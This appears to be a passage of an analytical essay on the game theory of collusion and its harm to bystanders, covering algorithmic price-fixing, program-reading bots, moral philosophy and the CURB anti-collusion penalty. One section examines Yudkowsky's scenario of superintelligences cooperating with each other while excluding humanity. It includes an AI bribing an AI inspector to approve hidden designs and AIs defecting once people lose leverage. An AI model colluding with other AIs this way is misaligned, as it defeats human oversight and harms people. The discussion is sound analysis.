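The players behave identically in all three cases. In one of the population experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, a slight rise in transparency moved every population from defection to cooperation. With that change, the bystander loses 6 per game if k is −3 and gains 6 if k is 3. A bystander who learns only that the players now understand each other better can't tell whether it will benefit.

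In real markets, k often depends on how the players make their gains. When sellers agree on a high price, their extra profit comes from the customers they harm. The invariance argument implies only that the sellers would have the same incentives if the money came from somewhere else.

### A formal definition of collusion

Sivachandran and Paleja base their definition of collusion on Abreu's *simple penal codes*. A simple penal code consists of an initial path of play and a punishment path for each player. If only one player departs from the current path, everyone switches to that player's punishment path. If several depart at once, play continues as before. The code must be an equilibrium after every history. It is *trivial* if all its paths are the same, because departing then has no consequences.

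Let W be the bystander's welfare added up over all rounds, with later rounds discounted as for the players. The players collude if both of these conditions hold:

- They follow a non-trivial simple penal code.
- W is lower on the initial path than it would be if they played the Nash equilibrium of the single game in every round.

Suppose two players of the running game cooperate under the threat of permanent defection. If δ is 0.9 and k is −3, W is −60 on the initial path and 0 under constant defection, so the players are colluding. If k is 3, W is 60, and the same strategies don't count as collusion. Collusion in this sense needn't reduce total welfare. When k is −1, the players are still colluding, but they gain more than the bystander loses.

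The first condition makes the definition narrower than it may seem. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that firms whose pricing algorithms learn by trial and error can sustain a high price without punishment. It calls this "naive collusion" and notes that tests for punishment can miss it. Two DupocBots that cooperate in a single round also fall outside the definition, since there are no later rounds in which to punish anyone, yet the bystander still loses 6. A broader definition would cover both cases by counting any cooperation that leaves a third party worse off than if the players had not cooperated. This definition still needs a benchmark for what the players would otherwise do, which may be unclear if the single game has several Nash equilibria.

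According to *Learning to Charge More*, coordination without communication is generally lawful, and so are high prices set by algorithms that never communicate. But in 2015 the US Department of Justice acted in a case where people selling posters on Amazon had agreed on prices and written code to carry out the agreement. A customer who pays the same inflated price is equally badly off whether or not the sellers agreed on it.

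Hammond and colleagues list three ways in which groups of AI agents can fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In the first two, the agents fail to cooperate. Colluding agents do cooperate, which is a failure only from the point of view of someone who wanted them to compete.

### Firms that learn each other's algorithms

Under the folk theorem, competitive pricing is always one of the possible equilibria, even for patient firms. Salcedo (2016), in *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, describes a market in which it isn't. The model makes the following assumptions:

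- Two identical firms sell to customers who arrive one at a time, at random moments.
- Each firm sets its prices with an algorithm that has finitely many internal states and reacts to past prices.
- A firm can replace its algorithm only at random moments, which occur independently for the two firms.
- When a firm gets this chance, it knows its rival's current algorithm.
- Relative to the interest rate, customers arrive often and chances to replace an algorithm are rare.

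Salcedo's theorem covers every equilibrium in which firms would carry out their threats. In any such equilibrium, once both firms have had a chance to revise, there is a high probability that their expected joint profits from then on are close to a monopolist's.

A two-day version of the running game shows why competitive pricing fails. Let cooperation mean charging the high price. Suppose firm 1's algorithm defects on day 1 and on day 2 copies what firm 2 did on day 1. Firm 2 reads this algorithm before choosing its own. Let m be the probability that firm 1 replaces its algorithm before day 2.

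- If firm 2 defects on day 1, it gets 0 that day. On day 2 it can get more than 0 only if firm 1 has changed its algorithm, so its expected total is at most 3m.
- If firm 2 cooperates on day 1 and defects on day 2, it first loses 1. It then gets 3 if firm 1 still has the same algorithm and at least 0 otherwise, for an expected total of at least 2 − 3m.

Cooperating on day 1 is therefore better if m is below 1/3. (Salcedo's own example has slightly different payoffs and a threshold of 1/4.) Firm 1 also benefits, because it gets 3 on day 1 and loses at most 1 on day 2. If firm 2 has no chance to respond and defects on both days, firm 1 gets 0, the same as under competitive pricing. So if both firms were expected to defect throughout, either could do better by adopting this copying algorithm.

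An algorithm that stays in place for a while acts as a visible commitment, and the rival's best reply is to cooperate. In the full proof, a firm adopts a grim trigger that charges a profitable price as long as its rival does. If revisions are rare, the rival does best to match that price for many customers in a row.

This result predicts cooperation where the folk theorem only permits it, and the firms' customers pay higher prices as a result. But Lamba and Zhuk (2026), in *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*, object that the prediction depends on firms almost never revising their algorithms. They confirm Salcedo's result for firms with two possible prices and calculate how rare revisions must be for their proof to work. In the running game, with an interest rate of 5% a year, each firm could revise only about once in 160 years. Their simulations of a similar game suggest the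 result still holds when firms revise about once in 30 years, which is still far too rare to be realistic. When firms revise more often, competitive pricing becomes possible again.

Lamba and Zhuk nevertheless expect high prices, because the strategies that support competition look contrived. In one case, the firms had to respond to a single switch to price-copying with an irregular series of algorithms, the first 13 of which always charged the low price. In the main paper, *Pricing with algorithms* (2022), they therefore assume that a firm's choice of algorithm depends only on its rival's current one. They also assume that algorithms react so fast that only the prices they settle on matter.

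Suppose firm A always charges the low price. Firm B loses nothing by copying A's price, since both then charge the low price anyway. When A next revises its strategy, its best reply is to start with the high price and then copy B, so both charge the high price from then on. Lamba and Zhuk's conditions imply that, under these assumptions, the running game always ends in mutual cooperation, however often the firms revise. With more than two possible prices, both firms earn more than under competition, and at least one eventually earns at least about as much as under monopoly pricing.

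Customers appear in this model only as a probability of buying at given prices. When a firm is indifferent between two algorithms, Lamba and Zhuk assume that it chooses the one its rival prefers. The firm would do equally well by choosing the one its customers prefer.

The prices customers pay may even depend on technical details of how sellers' pricing algorithms learn. *Learning to Charge More* cites research finding that algorithms could keep prices close to monopoly levels when they learned only from the prices they had actually charged. Algorithms that also estimated what other prices would have earned set competitive prices.

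### The share of someone who adds nothing

An equilibrium need not be fair, so a bystander might hope for more from a theory of fair division. The best known is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It divides what a group can achieve according to how much each member adds. A member's share is the average amount by which the total rises when that member joins, taken over every order in which the members could join.

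Shapley derived the formula from a few axioms. One of them, the *null-player axiom*, gives zero to anyone who never adds anything. In the running game, each of the two players can secure 0 alone, and together they can get 4. The bystander adds nothing, whatever order the three join in, so the shares are 2, 2 and 0. The bystander's zero is its share of the gains and doesn't include the 6 it loses.

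The bystander's share changes if its own welfare counts towards the total. Let the value of a group be the highest total welfare its members can guarantee themselves. In the river example, the bystander alone can guarantee only −6, and the two players together can guarantee 4. All three together can guarantee 0, because their combined welfare is highest when both players defect. The Shapley value then gives each player about 1.67 and the bystander about −3.33. In effect, the bystander pays the players to leave the river alone. It would need money and a way to make a binding deal, and it would then no longer be a bystander.

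### The program that always cooperates

CooperateBot is the closest of the programs to a bystander. It is a player, since it has its own action and payoff, but nothing the others do to it changes its behaviour. FairBot cooperates with it, while PrudentBot exploits it.

FairBot has no concern for CooperateBot's welfare and doesn't exploit it only because FairBot doesn't check whether its opponent's cooperation depends on its own. This leniency doesn't extend to bystanders. If two FairBots play the river version of the running game, they cooperate with each other and the bystander loses 6.

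Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot with a deliberately silly example. You have a cold and would rather stay at home than infect your friends. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, but you know it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates. Nobody would feel obliged to repay the virus by going out and spreading it. They argue that almost anything that seems to pursue a goal could count as a CooperateBot in some such game, so it makes no sense to cooperate with every CooperateBot.

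They allow two exceptions. If the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, people might well negotiate with it. And if people cared about viruses as much as about their friends, the payoffs would change, so the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. A bystander meets neither condition, because it can't respond to the players and its welfare is not among their payoffs.

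The example is persuasive largely because hardly anyone thinks a virus has interests that matter. The same reasoning would apply to an infant or a hen that could neither retaliate nor bargain, if the player didn't care about it. The example shows that not everything that can be described as a cooperator deserves cooperation, but it doesn't show that only those who can respond deserve it.

Selection can also work against unconditional cooperators. CooperateBot usually survived when Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs, but PrudentBot wasn't one of the eight. Suppose a share c of a population uses CooperateBot and the rest use FairBot, so that everyone gets 2. With no limit on proof length, a newly arrived PrudentBot averages 2 + c, so it spreads. CooperateBot loses 1 each time it meets PrudentBot, while FairBot still gets 2, so CooperateBot's share shrinks towards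 zero.

### Twenty superintelligences and humanity

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the paper that introduced PrudentBot, fears that AI systems will cooperate with each other and exclude people. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) imagines 20 superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than people, that have different goals and share the world with humanity. He argues that in the natural equilibrium, "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity", because people can't reason reliably about the code of such systems.

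Yudkowsky concludes that people can't protect themselves by having advanced AI systems check one another. In his example, an AI that secretly wants to make staples designs tiny machines, and another that secretly wants to make paperclips inspects the designs. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any inspector that approves the designs. An inspector that can verify this commitment has a reason to approve them, but a human inspector couldn't verify it.

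Program games support part of this claim. Suppose each of the 20 AIs and humanity plays the running game once with every other party. The AIs can read one another's programs, but humanity can't read any of them. Since cooperation in a single round requires that each side can read the other, humanity and the AIs defect against each other. If the AIs all use DupocBot with one another, each AI gets 2 from each of the 19 others, or 38 in total, and humanity gets 0. No party can gain by changing only its own program, so Yudkowsky's outcome is an equilibrium. By the invariance argument, the outcome would still be an equilibrium if the AIs' cooperation also did further harm to humanity.

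But many other outcomes are also equilibria. All the AIs could defect against one another, or they could form two blocs of ten whose programs cooperate only within their own bloc. Any division of the AIs into groups can be an equilibrium, and there are about 52 trillion ways to divide 20 agents into groups. This count doesn't measure how likely any outcome is. Every AI does better in a single group of 20 than in any other division, so AIs that could discuss the matter would have a good reason to choose it. It is therefore plausible that they would select this equilibrium, but the theorems prove only that it exists.

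Agreeing on how to divide the gains could also be hard. Barasz and colleagues list games with more than two players among their open problems. They find it easier to imagine two agents cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma than three agents dividing a prize that they get only if a majority agrees on a split. Suppose the prize is 12 and agents A and B plan to take 6 each. C can offer A 8 and keep 4, which is better for both of them. B can then offer C 6 and keep 6. Whatever the division, two of the three could do better by sharing the prize between themselves.

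An outsider can benefit from this. If humanity has the third vote, each AI has a reason to bid for its support. Likewise, an AI that expects to get 2 from a conspiracy would do better to expose it for any larger reward. But the other conspirators can raise their offers too, and may have more to offer, particularly if they plan to divide up everything people own. The informer would also have to trust people to deliver the reward, and people would have to be able to tell a genuine warning from a false one.

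Human history has examples of both outcomes. Britain and France courted Native American nations as allies in their wars against each other. In 1884 and 1885, rival European powers met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming African territory, with no African representatives present.

Some of the 20 AIs might also value human welfare. It would then be part of their payoffs, and they might prefer a coalition that included humanity. How much this would help people depends on how many such AIs there were and how powerful they were.

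A more basic reply is that humanity isn't a bystander. People own the computers, supply the electricity and can switch machines off. They also don't need to understand an AI's code to respond to its past behavior. In a repeated game, the threat to stop cooperating can therefore sustain cooperation between a person and a patient AI. Yudkowsky's point about unreadable code rules out one way of cooperating with humanity, but not this one.

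That route works only while people can withhold something the AIs need. If the AIs became able to disable people, humanity's minmax value might be very low. If the AIs know exactly when they will stop needing people, they know which round is the last before that date, and cooperation with humanity unravels from that round back to the first. Cooperation can last if they are unsure of the date. In the running game, an AI that doesn't otherwise discount the future can be deterred from defecting as long as there is always at least a one-in-three chance that people will still have this leverage in the next round.

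## How a bystander could come to be protected

Changing a bystander's welfare function w does not change the set of equilibria among the players. The bystander can therefore count on protection only if something else in the model changes: what the players want, who can move, what the players know about one another, or the rules of the game.

### Players who care

Suppose each player adds λ times the bystander's welfare to its own payoff. A player with λ = 0 is selfish, and one with λ = 1 values the bystander's welfare as much as its own payoff. In the river version of the running game, two cooperators get 2 each and the bystander loses 6, so cooperation is worth 2 − 6λ to each player, compared with 0 for mutual defection. If both have the same λ, they gain from cooperating whenever λ is below 1/3. At λ = 0.25, for example, cooperation is still worth 0.5 to each player, so they continue to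 poison the river.

If only player 1 cares about the bystander, the threshold is higher, because player 2 can offer player 1 a better deal. Suppose player 2 always cooperates and player 1 cooperates a third of the time. Player 1's own payoff is 3 − 1/3 = 8/3, and the bystander loses 3 × 4/3 = 4, so the deal is worth 8/3 − 4λ to player 1. Player 2 gets 3 × 1/3 − 1 = 0, the same as without a deal. This is therefore the best deal player 2 can offer without losing by it, and it accepts if player 1 cooperates slightly more often.

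| Player 1's λ | Equal deal is worth | Best unequal deal is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | −2.5 | −0.33 |

Player 1 refuses every deal only if its λ exceeds 2/3. At λ = 0.5 it would turn down equal cooperation but accept the unequal deal, in which player 2 in effect gives it enough extra payoff to outweigh the harm to the bystander. Patient players can sustain such a deal in the repeated game, and programs that read each other's code can sustain it in a single round.

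Both thresholds follow from the same sum. Each cooperative act costs one player 1, gives the other 3 and costs the bystander 3. If the players give the bystander's welfare weights of λ₁ and λ₂, the act changes the sum of what they value by 2 − 3(λ₁ + λ₂). When λ₁ + λ₂ is above 2/3, the change is negative, so no deal can make both players better off by their own values. If each act cost the bystander 300 instead of 3, the threshold would be 1/150. Slight concern for the bystander can therefore prevent great harm, but it does little to prevent harm only somewhat larger than the players' gain.

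Too much concern for the bystander creates a different danger, because the other player can use the bystander as a hostage. This can happen only if a player's λ is above 1, so that it cares more about the bystander than about itself, as a parent might. Suppose player 1's λ is 2 and player 2 is selfish. Player 2 can threaten to cooperate in every round. Player 1 would then gain 3, but the bystander would lose 3, which player 1 counts as 6, leaving it with a net loss of 3. To avoid this, player 1 would agree to cooperate in 40% of rounds while player 2 defects, an outcome it values at −2.8. Player 2 then gets 1.2 a round and the bystander loses 1.2. By the folk theorem, a patient player 2 can make the threat credible.

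The theory does not supply λ, however, and a player who cares about the bystander protects it only if the other players need that player's cooperation. If any two of three firms could poison the river together, one firm's refusal would not stop the other two from making a deal.

### Giving the bystander a move

A bystander with a move of its own becomes a player, and the folk theorem then guarantees it at least its minmax value. How much this protects it depends on the move. In the river example, the people downstream can lose 6 a round. If they could install a filter that removed all the poison but lowered their payoff by 2 a round, they could limit their loss to 2. The theorem would still allow equilibria in which they lose nearly 2 in every round.

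Even an equal vote may not guarantee an agent anything. Suppose A, B and C divide 12 by majority vote. Each names a division, and if at least two name the same one, it takes effect. Otherwise nobody gets anything. A and B both name 6 each for themselves and 0 for C, while C names 4 for everyone. If A alone switches to C's division, A gets 4 instead of 6, and if A names anything else, A gets 0. The same is true of B, and C can't change the result. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and C gets its minmax value of 0. It is also an equilibrium for all three to name the equal division, but the rules don't favour it.

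If C could make A an offer before the vote, it could break up A and B's agreement, as in the earlier example of three agents dividing a prize. In a repeated game, though, A and B can protect their agreement with a rule that if either accepts an outsider's offer, the other two share the 12 equally from then on. Even if C offers A the whole 12, A gets 12 once and nothing afterwards. Staying with B is worth 6/(1 − δ) to A, which is at least as much if the discount factor δ is 1/2 or more. Patience therefore helps A and B keep excluding C, just as it makes cooperation possible between two players.

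### Hume and Gauthier on the powerless

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined a species with no effective move. Its members live among people and can reason, but are too weak to resist or make anyone feel their resentment. He thought "the laws of humanity" would bind people to treat these creatures gently, but people would not "lie under any restraint of justice" towards them, and the creatures could own nothing.

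Hume held that justice exists because it is useful. Among people of roughly equal strength, everyone gains if all respect one another's property, but the strong gain nothing by restraining themselves towards those who can't retaliate. What Hume called humanity resembles a positive λ, and what he called justice resembles the restraint of players who would otherwise suffer for their actions.

Hume thought that people plainly stand in this relation to animals. He said Europeans had been tempted to imagine that they stood in the same relation to the native peoples they colonized, and so had abandoned both justice and humanity. The word "imagine" suggests that they were wrong, and they may have treated players as bystanders. Hume also observed that men in many nations had reduced women to something like slavery and, if united, had the force to keep them there. But women could commonly "break the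 confederacy" by winning men over, much as C does by making A an offer.

David Gauthier accepted the harsher side of this view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which derives moral rules from what rational people would agree to for their mutual advantage. As Sugden (2021) notes in *Hume's Theory of Justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, Gauthier wrote that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He knew this would offend many readers' intuitions, but replied that such intuitions carry little weight if morality is to be part of the theory of rational choice.

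### A reply from mutual advantage

In *Strategic Justice*, Peter Vanderschraaf argues that self-interested people can sustain rules that also benefit those who will never contribute. Sugden explains the argument with a simpler game, modelled on the collections that workers in some British communities took for sick colleagues before the welfare state. In each period, one worker chosen at random is sick, and the others decide whether to contribute. A worker who should contribute but doesn't loses "good standing" and gets no help if sick, until they have contributed again. Workers who can never contribute always keep their good standing.

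Suppose there are ten workers, one of whom can never contribute, and that each contribution takes 1 from the giver and is worth 3 to the sick worker. An able worker gives up 1 whenever someone else is sick, an average of 0.9 a period. It is sick in one period out of ten and then receives 3 from each of the eight other able workers, an average of 2.4 a period. Its net gain is 1.5 a period. If it refuses to help the worker who can't contribute, it keeps 1 but has a one-in-ten chance of falling sick in the next period and missing the 24 it would have received. A reasonably patient worker therefore contributes out of self-interest. If five workers can't contribute, each able worker still gains 0.3 a period, but if seven can't, each loses 0.3.

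The best objection is probably the one in Eriksson's *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (2022). If the able workers can tell who will never contribute, they do better to leave that person out. In the example, each worker would then give up only 0.8 a period and still receive 2.4, gaining 1.6 instead of 1.5. The right punishments can sustain almost any behaviour among self-interested people, but Eriksson finds no reason why such people would set up punishments that require them to share with the permanently powerless.

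Some philosophers answer that hardly anyone is permanently powerless. A person who can't walk may be unable to contribute in a town full of stairs but able to contribute in one with ramps. Eriksson replies that self-interested people would build the ramps only if the extra contributions were worth more to them than the ramps cost.

The dispute is partly about what a theory of justice has to show. In *Three Vulnerability Objections to Justice as Mutual Advantage*, Van Schoelandt (2022) distinguishes three objections: that rules for mutual advantage cannot protect the vulnerable, that they don't guarantee protection, and that they probably won't provide it. Vanderschraaf's example answers only the first. Van Schoelandt concedes that the rules cannot guarantee protection, but argues that a guarantee is too much to demand. How likely protection is remains a question for further research.

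Sugden agrees that including people who can't contribute isn't mutually advantageous, but he thinks it may happen anyway. Once people accept that everyone who is well should contribute, it is a small step to add "if they can". They might also think it inhumane to exclude someone for being unable to contribute. After the more generous rule is in place, each worker follows it out of self-interest.

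This combination is promising because it requires very little compassion. Excluding the tenth worker raises each able worker's payoff by 0.1 a period and lowers the tenth worker's by 2.7, so an able worker prefers inclusion if its concern for the tenth worker, λ, is above 1/27. Able workers need this concern only when the group chooses its rule. In the river example, λ must reach 1/3, because each player would have to give up 2 to spare the bystander a loss of 6.

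### Not knowing who can respond

Eriksson's objection depends on the players being able to recognize the powerless. If they can't, they may have to treat everyone with some care. Suppose each player gains 2 by poisoning the river if the people downstream can do nothing, but loses 18 if those people can block the factory road. If q is the probability that they can, each player's expected gain from going ahead is 2(1 − q) − 18q, or 2 − 20q, so the players hold back if q is above 10%.

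This protects people who are in fact powerless only while the players are unsure whether those people can retaliate, and the players have a reason to find out. It gives hens little protection, because nobody seriously wonders whether a caged hen will retaliate.

A player might also be unsure of its own strength relative to others. A civilization that meets a weaker one doesn't know whether it will later meet a stronger one, which might treat it by the same rule it applied to the weaker one. This possibility has led some theorists to ask whether there are norms of restraint that very different agents would all accept.

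### Norms about boundaries

In 2023, Andrew Critch argued that respect for boundaries may be such a norm. His argument concerns civilizations so far apart that they can't communicate, though each can reason about what the others would think. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Civilizations don't need to simulate one another to reach agreement. They can write arguments about one another, and some self-referring arguments end after a few steps, as proofs based on Löb's theorem do.
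2. Bargaining with each distant civilization separately is inefficient. It is better to work out what a great many of them would accept.
3. The norms that many would accept are likely to be ones that everyone can find independently and expects others to find too.
4. Boundaries are good candidates because they exist whatever anyone's tastes may be. Critch's examples include cell membranes, skin, fences, firewalls and national borders.

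Respecting a boundary, in Critch's sense, means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Someone who thinks about the rule "get my consent before entering my home" can easily imagine many others thinking about it and approving. That is harder to imagine for a rule about following each season's fashions. Critch suggests that moral philosophers have long done something similar when they ask which norms everyone subject to them would still accept after reflection.

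He doesn't claim to have proved that boundaries have this status, and he leaves the detailed case for later. He also strongly suspects that such norms are not compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey them automatically, and he points out that people often violate them too. The argument therefore doesn't guarantee safety from AI.

The norm would directly help some bystanders, such as people downstream of a poisoned river, because the poison enters their bodies without their consent. This holds whether or not they could retaliate. The norm would do less for a cartel's customers, who pay too much but agree to every purchase. People not yet born have no boundary to cross, and a hen has a physical boundary but can't give or refuse consent in any ordinary sense.

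The scope of the norm is also uncertain. Only beings that can reflect on norms take part in the imagined agreement. They might agree to respect the boundaries of all living things, or only those of other beings that can reflect on norms. The second rule is about as simple and less of a burden to them.

*Respect for Boundaries as Non-Arbitrary Coordination Norms*, a response to Critch, gives a more familiar reason why the norm might spread. Some poker players cheat by "angle shooting", for example by pretending to match a bet without putting in the full amount. Honest players leave tables that allow this, so tables that enforce a norm against it gain players, as in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperators can choose their partners. This explains why players would respect one another's boundaries, but not why they would respect those of the people downstream. Those people are not players,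 and the players lose nothing if they move away.

### Cooperation with distant agents

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) proposes a reason to help agents that can never return the help. The proposal is for agents that treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents choose, however far away those agents are. If the universe is large enough to contain many agents that reason alike, one agent's choice to help with the others' goals is evidence that more of them are helping with its own.

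One of Oesterheld's examples is a ladder of participants who reason alike. Each can either take $2 or give the next participant $5, and none knows its position. Nobody can reward or punish the participant before it, so even endless repetition would not make giving worthwhile for a selfish player. But a participant that gives has evidence that the previous one gave too. If its choice raises the probability of this by more than 0.4, it expects to gain more than $5 × 0.4 = $2, which is what it gives up.

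The same reasoning could restrain a powerful civilization that meets a primitive one. Suppose its advisers recommend destroying the weaker civilization and taking its resources. If it follows this advice, it has evidence that stronger civilizations in similar situations do the same, perhaps to it or to others that share its goals.

This can fail when participants know their positions. The first participant on the ladder has no predecessor, so it keeps the $2. The second can work this out and does the same, and so on down the ladder. Oesterheld proposes that agents follow the policy they would have committed to before learning their positions. A civilization that knew it was the strongest anywhere would have this kind of reason to spare the others only if it followed such a policy.

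Who benefits is also limited because every participant on the ladder makes a choice, and the reasoning depends on the similarity between those choices. Oesterheld argues that agents can safely exclude anyone who doesn't cooperate on this basis. Those who do cooperate know the exclusion will never apply to them, so they can adopt it without fear of being left out. An infant or a hen can't reason this way and so has no direct claim to the benefits.

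Such beings can still benefit if the participants care about them. Oesterheld proposes that all participants pursue the same compromise, a weighted sum of everyone's goals. Suppose for simplicity that the compromise weights all payoffs equally, and that the two players in the river example are selfish. If ten distant participants each give the bystander's welfare a weight of 0.1, their weights total 1. This is above 2/3, so the compromise rules out poisoning the river, even though neither player cares about the bystander and none of the ten could have stopped the poisoning. Real agents would find such a sum hard to define because there is no agreed way to compare one agent's gains with another's.

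The compromise can also work against a bystander. In another of Oesterheld's examples, 20 sadists with similar ways of reasoning play a donation game in which the prizes are hours spent torturing a slave. Each does best by cooperating, because this gives the group more hours in total. The slave makes no choice in the game, and the sadists' cooperation only adds to the slave's suffering. The treatment of beings that can't reciprocate thus depends on what the participants value, as it did when only two players mattered.

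The argument also depends on strong assumptions about evidence. Oesterheld doubts that the decisions of ordinary people on Earth are often similar enough for it to apply, and relies instead on the vast number of agents elsewhere. If one agent's cooperation raised the probability that each of a billion others would cooperate by one percentage point, it could expect ten million more cooperators. But the agent has no way to check that figure, and has only weak evidence about what distant agents want. According to its *Overview* of later work, the Center on Long-Term Risk doesn't currently treat the idea, now called evidential cooperation in large worlds, as a research priority.

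### Penalties from outside

Competition law works by changing firms' payoffs, so it doesn't require them to care about their customers or to reason about distant civilizations. In the river example, suppose an authority charges a player t for each cooperative act. Mutual cooperation is then worth 2 − t to each player, so any charge above 2 stops it. Such a charge also stops every unequal deal, because each act brings the two players a combined gain of only 2.

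If the charge equals the harm, players go ahead only when their gains are greater than the harm. In the river example, a charge of 3 stops them. If each act harms the bystander by only 1, a charge of 1 still leaves each player with a gain of 1. The authority collects 2, which equals the bystander's loss, but the bystander still loses unless the authority pays it that money.

Fines work only if the authority can detect the offence, and pricing algorithms may coordinate without exchanging messages. Sivachandran and Paleja therefore penalize the retaliation that sustains high prices. Their method, CURB, compares the probabilities of an algorithm's actions after its rival has undercut it with those after the rival has kept its price up. The difference ranges from 0, if the probabilities are identical, to 1, if the algorithm never takes the same action in both cases. A grim trigger strategy scores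 1, and a strategy of always defecting scores 0. CURB subtracts a multiple of this score from the algorithm's reward as it learns.

Sivachandran and Paleja prove that, for two players, a large enough penalty rules out every stable arrangement of this type that relies on punishment. Two algorithms might still each learn to charge the monopoly price whatever the other does, so CURB also feeds each one invented experiences in which it cuts its price and the rival doesn't retaliate.

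In a test of the method, simulated firms learned by trial and error to choose among 15 prices. The collusion index is 0 when their profits are at the competitive level and 1 when they match a monopolist's.

| Intervention with two firms | Collusion index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Training on a platform that favours sellers with lower prices | 0.07 |
| The same, but also taking past prices into account | 0.04 |
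| CURB, penalty strength 0.2 | 0.003 |
| CURB, penalty strength 0.5 | 0.002 |

The penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and the invented experiences alone made little difference. A penalty of 0.05 had almost no effect. With three firms, a penalty of 0.2 was no longer enough, but 0.5 still brought the index close to zero. CURB also worked when firms chose quantities instead of prices, and it substantially reduced collusion between firms that learned with neural networks.

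These are strong results for simulated markets, but the proof covers only two players, and Sivachandran and Paleja leave open whether the method would detect collusion that doesn't depend on punishment. The score also does not measure who benefits, so military rivals who limit their weapons by threatening to rearm would receive the same penalty as a cartel. Sivachandran and Paleja answer that the designer decides which actions count as defections, and can target only the coordination that harms third parties. This requires the designer to know about the third parties and want to protect them.

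### The authority's motive

CURB changes an algorithm's learning rule, so somebody has to install it. Two colluding firms wouldn't, because they would lose their extra profits. A regulator could require it, but the regulator is then another player whose payoffs determine what it does.

Suppose that enforcement costs the authority 1 a round and spares the bystander 6. An authority that gives the bystander's welfare a weight of λ will enforce the rule if 6λ is greater than 1, so λ has to be above 1/6. But the two players together gain 4 a round from cooperating, and could offer the authority nearly all of it not to enforce the rule. The authority will refuse any such offer only if 6λ − 1 is greater than 4, so λ has to be above 5/6. That is higher than 2/3, the total weight the two players would have to give the bystander's welfare to stop without any authority.

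Letting the authority keep the fines gives it a motive to impose them, but also to keep them low enough that the harm continues. If it charges slightly more than 2 for each act, the players stop and the authority collects nothing. If it charges 1.9, both players continue, the authority collects 3.8 a round, and the bystander still loses 6.

An authority has a more dependable motive to protect bystanders when people can remove it from office. A cartel's customers can vote, so a government that ignores them may lose power. Voting protects them by giving them a move outside the market, though like C they may still be outvoted. Hens and people not yet born can't vote, so they depend on voters who care about them. Eriksson's question about who would set up the punishments applies to those voters too.
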